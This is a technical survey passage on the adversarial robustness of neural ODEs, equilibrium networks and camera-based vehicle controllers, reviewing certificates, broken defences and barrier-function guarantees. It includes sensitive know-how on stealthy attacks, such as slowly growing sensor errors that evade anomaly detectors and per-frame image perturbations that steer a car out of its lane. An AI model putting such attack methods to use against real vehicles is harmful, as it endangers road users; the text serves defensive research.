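Stopping early prevents the collapse but does not make any label more robust. Suppose a single number z is positive for cats and negative for dogs, and follows dz/dt = −z until T = 5. The differences between values of z and their distances from zero all shrink to 0.7% of their original size. This is the same as dividing every score by about 150, so every picture keeps its label and its robust radius.

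Equilibrium networks, also called implicit networks, avoid the collapse because the picture stays in the equation. Jafarpour (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory*, defines the hidden state x for a picture u as the solution of

x = σ(Ax + Bu + b),

from which a final layer computes the scores. The solution is also the resting state of dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu + b). Contraction now helps, because it brings every starting state to the same x for a given picture, while different pictures can have different resting states.

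Without a condition like this, the network may not define an output. With one neuron and A = 2, the equation x = ReLU(2x + u) has two solutions, 0 and 1, when u = −1, and none when u = 1.

A simple sufficient condition is that the absolute values in each row of A add up to at most α, with α below 1, and that σ has slopes between 0 and 1. Let D be the largest difference between corresponding entries of the hidden states for two pictures, and β the largest entry of B(u − u′) in absolute value. Then D ≤ αD + β, so

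D ≤ β/(1 − α).

This is the same small-gain argument in the L-infinity measure. It proves a Lipschitz bound and therefore gives certificates, but contraction alone doesn't make the bound small. With α = 0.5 the hidden state can enlarge a difference twofold, and with α = 0.99 a hundredfold. Jafarpour reports, from measurements rather than proof, that equilibrium networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones and use much less memory.

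### A resting state for each class

A neural ODE can also keep classes apart by having several resting states. In *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs*, Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar (2024) do this for robot motion. They train a Lyapunov function with several chosen end points and correct the learned motion wherever that function would fall too slowly. Their proof allows a trajectory to stop at other points where the function is flat, so it doesn't guarantee arrival at a chosen end point.

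A classifier can use a different stable resting state for each class, but there must then be a boundary between those states where trajectories separate. For example, the equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable resting states at 1 and −1, which can stand for "cat" and "dog", and an unstable one at 0. Trajectories that start at 0.8 and 1.2 are only 0.00002 apart by T = 5. But those that start at 0.01 and −0.01 reach about 0.83 and −0.83, which makes the difference between them 83 times as large.

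This flow makes every answer look more decisive without moving the boundary. The state never changes sign, so the label at time T is the same as at time 0 and the robust radius is unchanged. In more dimensions, a neural ODE can bend the boundary, and training might move it away from ordinary pictures, but the stability of the resting states doesn't guarantee this.

Kang and colleagues built an image classifier called SODEF on this idea. An ordinary network turns the picture into a list of features, a neural ODE moves these features until T = 5, and a fixed last layer computes the class scores. The last layer has one direction per class, and the directions are spread as widely as possible. For ten classes, every pair is about 96 degrees apart. This should keep the resting states of different classes apart, since there is little room for disturbances around states that are close together.

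Training is also meant to start each picture's features near a stable resting state. It keeps f small there and puts conditions on the matrix that describes how each entry of f changes with each entry of z. The diagonal entries should be negative, and each should be larger in magnitude than the sum of the other magnitudes in its row. If the matrix meets these conditions at a resting state, small disturbances of that state die away.

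The underlying theorem guarantees that the effect of a sufficiently small change in the features fades if T is large enough, but it doesn't specify how small the change must be. Training also imposes the conditions only on average over the pictures. If a diagonal entry is −3 for half of them and +1 for the others, its average is −1, which meets the condition even though half the pictures violate it. The theorem also doesn't cover the network that computes the features, which comes before the stable part and may turn an invisible change to the picture into a large change in the features.

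Kang and colleagues separately tested the fixed last layer alone in two existing neural ODEs. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, the layer raised an ordinary neural ODE's accuracy from 12.9% to 47.6% under the one-step attack, but only from 7.8% to 14.7% under projected gradient. For SODEF as a whole, they reported accuracy up to 52.5 percentage points higher than TisODE's under projected gradient. Such comparisons are useful only if the attack finds most of the adversarial examples within its limits.

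### Gradients that misled the attack

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) proposed a stabilised neural ODE in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* and found that most of its apparent robustness was false. Their design couples two lists of numbers through a matrix W in one direction and −Wᵀ in the other. Without the activation function, the state would keep its length, like the frictionless spring. Their stability proof adds slight friction, but they generally set it to zero in the experiments.

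They trained these networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and compared them with an ordinary residual network trained adversarially with TRADES. With changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, the networks labeled the following percentages of pictures correctly.

| Network | Unaltered | Projected gradient, 20 steps | Projected gradient, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | Gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
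| Only first layer stabilised | 91.6 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 0 | 11.7 |
| All blocks stabilised | 89.4 | 61.6 | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary, trained with TRADES | 76.3 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 39.8 | 66.0 |

The projected gradient attack follows the gradient of cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a loss based on the gap between scores, and the gradient-free attack compares the network's outputs for randomly altered pictures. The lowest figure under attack in each row matters most, and it is zero for the network with a stabilised first layer. The gradient-free attack was fairly weak against the TRADES network but far more effective than projected gradient against the stabilised ones, which suggests that the stabilised networks' gradients are a poor guide to their weak points.

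Huang and colleagues blame solvers that adapt their step size. Such a solver chooses each step based on an estimate of its own error, so the steps change slightly as the attack alters the picture, and this disturbs the gradient. When they trained the same design with fixed-step solvers, accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks fell to 0%. An ordinary neural ODE, without the stabilising structure, also scored 42.7% with one adaptive solver and 0% with fixed steps.

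The comparison of solvers is weaker evidence than the Carlini–Wagner result, because each solver produced a differently trained network and Euler steps can destroy the stability of a spring-like flow. The proposed mechanism is also only partly established, though the adversarial examples exist whether or not it is correct. Reducing the solver's error tolerance a hundredfold should have made the gradients much cleaner, but it lowered accuracy under the 20-step attack only from 71.2% to 63.9%.

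Kang and colleagues tested their later design with the stronger AutoAttack. They used features from a TRADES network and reported that the neural ODE raised accuracy under attack from 53.7% to 57.8%, for changes of up to 8/255. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found a flaw in this test. Part of the test made adversarial examples for the TRADES network and then tried them on the full design. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network, so most of the pictures tried on the full design were unaltered.

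Croce and colleagues instead transferred the most damaging change found for each picture to the network with the neural ODE, whether or not that change had fooled the TRADES network. On 1,000 pictures, accuracy was 52.2% with the neural ODE and 53.9% without it. For L2 changes of up to 0.5, the figures were 58.2% and 59.1%. The stable layer therefore added no measurable robustness beyond adversarial training, and it doubled the time per picture.

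### Weights and corrections as controls

If depth is time, the weights of each layer can be seen as the control applied at one moment, and training as the search for controls that minimise the final loss. The backward pass computes how sensitive the loss is to the state after each layer, a sensitivity that control theorists call the costate. Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that the best controls must meet at each moment, given the state and the costate.

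This view can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. The attacker changes only the starting state, which affects later layers only through the first. A program can therefore hold the costate after the first layer fixed for several attack steps and recompute just that layer, instead of running the whole network each time. According to Huang and colleagues, *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses the principle to confine part of the work to the first layer, which greatly reduces the computation. The principle describes optimal training but doesn't bound the effect of an attack, so the trained network's robustness still has to be measured.

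Chen and colleagues (2021) instead apply controls while the network is classifying a picture. They assume that an adversarial change corrupts the hidden states more with each layer, and that the hidden states of ordinary pictures lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. For each new picture, their method uses gradient descent to find corrections to the hidden states that bring them closer to that surface.

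This controller compares each hidden state with the nearest state that looks ordinary, so an attack can shift its target, whereas a draught can't alter a thermostat's target temperature. Suppose that ordinary states lie on a horizontal line and an attack moves a state by 0.3 along the line and 0.4 away from it. The controller can remove the 0.4 but can't detect the 0.3, so an attacker who knows this can aim along the line.

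Chen and colleagues argued that attacks tailored to their defence were infeasible, partly because an attacker would have to drive the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues replied that the network can still be wrong when the corrections aren't zero. They rebuilt the defence for CIFAR-10 and allowed changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The corrections raised accuracy from 0% to 34.5% on adversarial examples made for the uncorrected network. Croce and colleagues then attacked the corrected network directly, treating the corrections as constants when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a stronger version of the attack reduced it to 5.6%. The corrections also made each prediction take 59 times as long.

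## Feedback loops that see through a camera

A car that steers by camera, unlike a classifier, can correct a mistake when the next picture arrives. In a common design, a network estimates the car's position from each picture and a conventional controller acts on the estimate. Other designs use a single network to convert pixels directly into steering commands.

Let x be the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, in metres. The network reports x + e, where e is its error, and the controller removes half of the reported offset before the next frame:

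x_next = x − 0.5(x + e).

This is the earlier scalar loop with the perception error as the disturbance. Once the effect of the starting position has faded, the offset is

−(½e₁ + ¼e₂ + ⅛e₃ + …),

where e₁ is the latest error, e₂ the one before it, and so on. The weights add up to 1, so if no error exceeds 0.1 m, the car settles within 0.1 m of the centre.

A single misread frame with e = 2 m moves a centred car 1 m to the left. If the network reads the later frames correctly, feedback halves the offset at each step, leaving about 3 cm five frames later. The same error in every frame drives the car 2 m to the left, where the network's estimate of its offset is zero and feedback no longer corrects it.

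One misread frame is enough to push a 1.8 m wide car out of a 3.5 m lane, because the car crosses the line at an offset of 0.85 m. With gentler steering, where the controller removes only a tenth of the reported offset per frame, one bad frame moves the car 0.2 m. But the persistent error still takes it to 2 m, and it crosses the line after six frames. Gentler steering also corrects less for wind, so a sideways push of 5 cm per frame leaves the car 0.5 m off centre instead of 0.1 m.

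Blur and poor lighting can cause persistent errors without an attacker. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, tested a robot arm that placed a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster. With motion blur, or in dim light with added noise, its success rate fell from 100% to at most 10%. Repairing each frame with a second network before the controller used it raised the rate to between 75% and 95%, over 20 trials per task and condition, but the method comes with no guarantee.

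An attacker can make an error persistent and hard to notice. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) studies false sensor readings that steer a vehicle into an unsafe state without alerting an anomaly detector. Such a detector might compare each reading with a prediction based on the previous one. In the lane example, if the error grows by 1 cm per frame, each reading differs from its prediction by only 1 cm, but the car steadily drifts out of its lane.

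### An error bound that holds near the training data

A guarantee for the loop needs a bound on e. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, derive one from the training data. Let R₀ be the largest error at the training positions. Suppose that within a radius r of each one, the error grows by at most S for every metre the car moves away. Then at a distance D ≤ r from the nearest training position, the error is at most R₀ + S·D.

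This is useful only if the car stays near the training positions, which depends in turn on the error. Let D₀ be the distance from the planned path to the training data, and Φ the largest offset that errors of size 1 can cause. If E is the largest error, then D is at most D₀ + ΦE. Combining the two bounds gives

E ≤ (R₀ + SD₀) / (1 − SΦ),

as long as SΦ is less than 1 and the resulting D is no larger than r. This is a small-gain argument in which perception is one of the two components.

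In the lane example Φ is 1. If the training images come from the lane centre, with R₀ = 0.05 m and S = 0.5, then E is at most 0.1 m and the car stays within 0.1 m of the centre. If S is 1.2, the error could be e = −1.2x. The network would then place a car that is 10 cm to the right of the centre 2 cm to the left of it, and each step would multiply the offset by 1.1. Dean and colleagues prove that for a class of systems the condition on S can't be relaxed, because when S violates it, some error function with slope S makes the loop unstable.

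The theorem assumes known linear dynamics. In its basic form, it also assumes that each position produces exactly one image. To estimate S, Dean and colleagues sample many positions around each training point, take the steepest growth in error they see, and add a margin that rests on a further smoothness assumption.

The experiments used synthetic images of a moving white circle and 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. The vehicle moved like a point mass pushed in two directions, which is much simpler than a car's motion. One of the perception methods was a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images. Over 200 runs, controllers that met the condition kept the system near the training data, while standard controllers let it drift away until perception failed. One of the standard controllers was designed for worst-case errors of a fixed size, but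 not for errors that grow as the car leaves familiar positions.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Sometimes the goal is only to keep a system out of danger, not to follow a particular path. A control barrier function h is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may let h fall, but more and more slowly as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. A filter changes the ordinary controller's output as little as possible to meet this condition.

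Suppose a car moves sideways at a speed u that it controls directly, and its position x must not exceed 1. Take h = 1 − x and require that h never falls faster than at rate h, which means u ≤ 1 − x. If the camera reads 0.2 too low, a safety filter that uses the reading uncorrected allows u ≤ 1.2 − x, and the car can end up at 1.2. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, subtract a margin proportional to the error bound. Here the margin is 0.2, and the car never passes 1. If the camera instead reads 0.2 too high, the filter with this margin stops the car at 0.6, so the guarantee can keep the car up to 0.4 short of the limit.

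In general the margin also includes a term that grows with the size of the control, because an error in the estimated state may also cause an error in the predicted effect of the control. The theorem assumes a known model of the plant, an image that determines the state uniquely, a known bound on the error for each image, and a control that satisfies the stricter condition everywhere in the safe region. The last assumption fails if the error bound is too large. Engineers then often let the filter violate the condition slightly, with a penalty for doing so, which weakens the guarantee.

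Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They trained the perception model on 800 images from a fixed virtual camera and set the error bound to 0.2. From the same start, the Segway left the safe region with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the filter that included the margin. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem's premise did not strictly hold.

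Larger margins can also make the control so sensitive that it fluctuates drastically when the state barely changes, according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025). *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes a known limit on the error of each state variable.

### Perception contracts

A single bound for all positions is stricter than necessary. Suppose the lane-keeping car has to stay within 0.5 m of the centre. At the centre, it can tolerate errors of up to 1 m in either direction. When it is 0.5 m to the right, it can tolerate an error of 1.5 m that makes it look farther right, since it then steers back towards the centre and beyond. But it can tolerate only 0.5 m of error that makes it look farther left. A single bound would have to be 0.5 m, the smallest of these limits.

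A perception contract captures this by listing the acceptable estimates for each state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) require a contract to meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real network's estimate is always on the list in every environment considered. Correctness means that any estimate on the list leads to a control that keeps the system in a chosen safe set. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), an algorithm builds a contract by learning the centre of each list from data, then adjusting the list's size and shape so that the loop is safe. A program checker verifies correctness, but only tests on recorded data support conformance.

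Miao and colleagues use contracts while the car is driving. For each reading, their method computes which states could have produced it, and the controller assumes the riskiest one. If the camera reports a gap of 30 m to the car ahead, and that reading can occur at any gap from 20 to 35 m, the car brakes as if the gap were 20 m. The proof assumes that a control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for braking but doubtful for steering, because steering left can keep a car near the right-hand line in its lane but take a car near the left-hand line out of it.

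The tests combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios in CARLA. With perfect perception, every run was safe. With one standard network detecting vehicles and another detecting lanes, the car left its lane or crashed in 45 scenarios, and the nine safe ones all had clear skies. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened those runs by only 2.8% on average.

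Miao and colleagues trained another network to find the possible states for each reading, using about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states. On test data, its answers included the true state 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to readings for which the network's answers left out the true state. Nine of the 12 involved the same steering rule and none involved the simplest one, so the choice of controller seems to matter as well.

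### VISION-SLS: planning around what the camera can't see

A controller can also choose a path on which the camera works well. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans the path and the feedback together. A large pretrained vision network, DINOv2, extracts features from each image, and a smaller trained network reduces these to a few numbers that depend almost linearly on the state. A curve fitted to the remaining errors gives an error bound for each state.

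The method chooses how the loop responds to each past error, rather than choosing the controller's gains directly. In the lane example, these responses are the weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The farthest the vehicle can stray from its path is the sum of the responses' absolute values, each multiplied by the error bound where that error occurs. This distance defines a tube around the path, and the program keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles and tries to make it narrow. The planned path therefore avoids places where the camera sees badly, when the detour is worthwhile.

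In one simulated task, a car crosses a car park under an overhead camera whose view is partly hidden by a dark patch. In another, a quadrotor uses its own camera to fly past obstacles. The table covers 750 runs per task.

| Controller | Car reached goal | Car broke a constraint | Quadrotor reached goal | Quadrotor broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISION-SLS | 98.5% | 1.6% | 100% | 0% |
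| Plans as if perception were perfect | 93.5% | 6.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Seeks clear views, keeps no margin | 48.1% | 55.9% | 29.5% | 92.8% |

The first controller sometimes broke a constraint, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed, most likely the error bound. The fitted curve covered 91.4% of the errors at 500 test positions when calibrated on 50 images, and 99% when calibrated on either 500 or 1,500. The fitting procedure allows a few errors to lie above the curve, because covering every outlier could make the bound too loose to be useful. If 1% of readings exceeded the bound independently, about a quarter of the car's 30-step runs would contain at least one such reading. Only 1.6% of runs ended in a violation, so most of the errors above the bound were probably too brief or too small to cause one.

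Leeman and colleagues also drove a small wheeled robot through an office using its onboard camera, and it stayed within the computed tubes in all three runs. This shows that the method can run on real hardware, but three successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

### Proofs that start from the image

A proof doesn't need an assumed error bound if there is an exact formula for the image that each state produces. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses simple simulated systems that have such a formula, such as Acrobot, a pendulum with two linked arms.

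The method starts from a range of states, such as a first arm between 45 and 50 degrees and a second between 10 and 13. It treats each arm as a separate cut-out that rotates and shifts with these angles, and computes the highest and lowest value each pixel can take. It then combines the cut-outs into bounds on the whole picture and passes these through the controller, a six-layer network that reads the pixels directly, to get a range of possible controls. It uses the equations of motion to turn this into a range of next states, then repeats the process.

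These bounds track how the pixels change together, so they can cover a rotation without covering every other change of the same L2 size.

Estornell and colleagues computed ranges that provably contain every reachable state for a single pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and Acrobot, using colour pictures of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding one picture took 4 to 26 seconds. The ranges were informative for several steps but widened with time, especially for Acrobot's second arm. The guarantee covers every picture that the simulator can draw from the allowed states. It doesn't cover a picture that someone has altered, and a real camera has no exact formula like the simulator's.

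*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a trained network that generates a picture from a state. This could extend the method to scenes too complex to describe by hand. The proof applies to the generated pictures, so one still has to bound how much the real pictures differ from them.

### Ordinary images and chosen ones

The error bounds in these loops come from untampered images, except in fully simulated worlds. Even for such images, the bounds are weaker than they look. If the error stays below 0.1 m on 10,000 independent test frames, the true share of frames with larger errors is probably below 3 in 10,000. At 15 frames a second, that still allows one larger error every four minutes. Dean and colleagues point out that learning theory usually bounds average error, while control needs the worst case, and that standard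 resampling methods don't reliably estimate a maximum. Showing 99.999% reliability can take billions of samples.

Rare, random errors do little harm to a feedback loop that recovers from brief mistakes, but an attacker can cause errors deliberately. The slope S in the 2019 theorem describes how the error changes when the car moves and the picture changes with it. An attacker changes the pixels without moving the car, so testing more positions doesn't show how the error will change. The theorem allows for an adversary who chooses the disturbances that push the vehicle, but not one who alters its pictures. Since tiny, chosen changes to an image can change an ordinary classifier's answer, we should expect an ordinary position estimator to be fragile too. An attacker who can cause a large enough error in every frame can then put the car wherever they want.

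Some researchers no longer try to bound perception errors. Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues argue in *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) that these errors are hard to bound because they combine small noise with occasional large outliers. They train a racing controller in simulation to imitate a teacher that knows the whole track, so that it learns from data how much to rely on its camera. The controller raced well on new tracks, but its training doesn't prove that it can handle new kinds of error. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) keeps a formal analysis but uses the errors that a landing-pad detector made in simulation, which again reflect ordinary conditions.

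### Certified estimates, second sensors and fallbacks

A position estimate has an advantage over a label because it doesn't have to jump when the image changes slightly. If an estimator has an L2 Lipschitz constant of L, in metres per unit of change in the image, an attacker's change of size δ can add at most Lδ to the error. If the ordinary error is at most 0.05 m, L is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the total error is at most 0.1 m, and the lane-keeping car stays within 0.1 m of the centre even if the attacker changes every frame by that amount.

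Such an estimator is possible in principle. To distinguish positions 1 m apart, it needs their images to differ by about 10 in L2 distance. Shifting a single vertical edge of moderate contrast, 600 pixels tall, by one pixel changes a colour image by about 21.

This calculation has two weaknesses. The 0.05 m for ordinary images still has to come from tests, and physical attacks can be far larger than 0.5. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each color value by half the brightness range has an L2 size of 43, which would allow an error of 4.3 m.

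Camera geometry can replace some of the testing. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses the equations of perspective to design networks that estimate an aircraft's position relative to a runway with a provable error bound. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) computes a set of positions and orientations that must contain the true one. In one test, it did so for all 100 simulated images of a runway target. Both methods rely on knowing what the target looks like, so repainted runway markings could violate their assumptions.

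Independent sensors can provide the missing bound without any assumption about the camera. Suppose a car has three position sensors and uses the middle reading. If at least two are accurate to 0.1 m, so is the middle reading, however wrong an attacker makes the third. With only a camera and one other sensor, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but the car can stop when it happens. If the other sensor is accurate to 0.1 m and the car stops whenever the readings differ by more than 0.2 m, the camera's error can't exceed 0.3 m while the car is using it.

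Two cameras with similar networks wouldn't count as independent, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. The guarantee is also limited by the reliability of the sensor that the attacker can't reach. An attacker can still force the car to stop, which may be dangerous on a motorway.

A fallback, such as stopping, has to remain possible. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) develops a controller that keeps the system in states from which a backup manoeuvre would still be safe. Its guarantee holds only if errors in the estimated state stay within a known bound. A fallback therefore helps against an attacker only if it uses another sensor, or none, and if something other than the attacked camera triggers it in time.

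### Guarantees when an attacker picks the pixels

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved that a realistic vehicle stays safe when an attacker can change every frame from its camera. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that leading verification tools analyse networks in isolation, and that research on whole feedback loops often uses small controllers that read the state directly and are easier to verify.

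The closest results come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends randomised smoothing from a single picture to a whole run. It proves a lower limit on the expected total reward when an attacker may change every observation, as long as the total L2 size of the changes stays within a budget. The proof doesn't require every action to stay the same, so it can account for a loop's ability to recover.

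However, the budget covers the entire run, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over 900 frames (one minute at 15 frames a second) can change each frame by only a thirtieth of the total. The guarantee also applies only to the average reward. If a run earns 1 for staying in the lane and 0 otherwise, a guaranteed expected reward of 0.95 still allows the car to leave its lane in one run out of twenty. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends such certificates to other measures of change and to attacks on the actions themselves.

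*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) certifies safety instead of reward. It uses either α,β-CROWN or a form of smoothing to bound how far a limited change to the observation can move the estimated state. It then checks which actions the controller could take in that range. The method is close to what the lane-keeping car needs, but it still requires an accurate state estimate to begin with.

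*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) tracks the effects of an attack over a whole run. Its method learns a model of the environment, repeatedly connects it to the controller and the attacker, and computes a lower bound on the worst-case reward. The bound holds for a real vehicle only if the learned model accounts for everything the vehicle might do.
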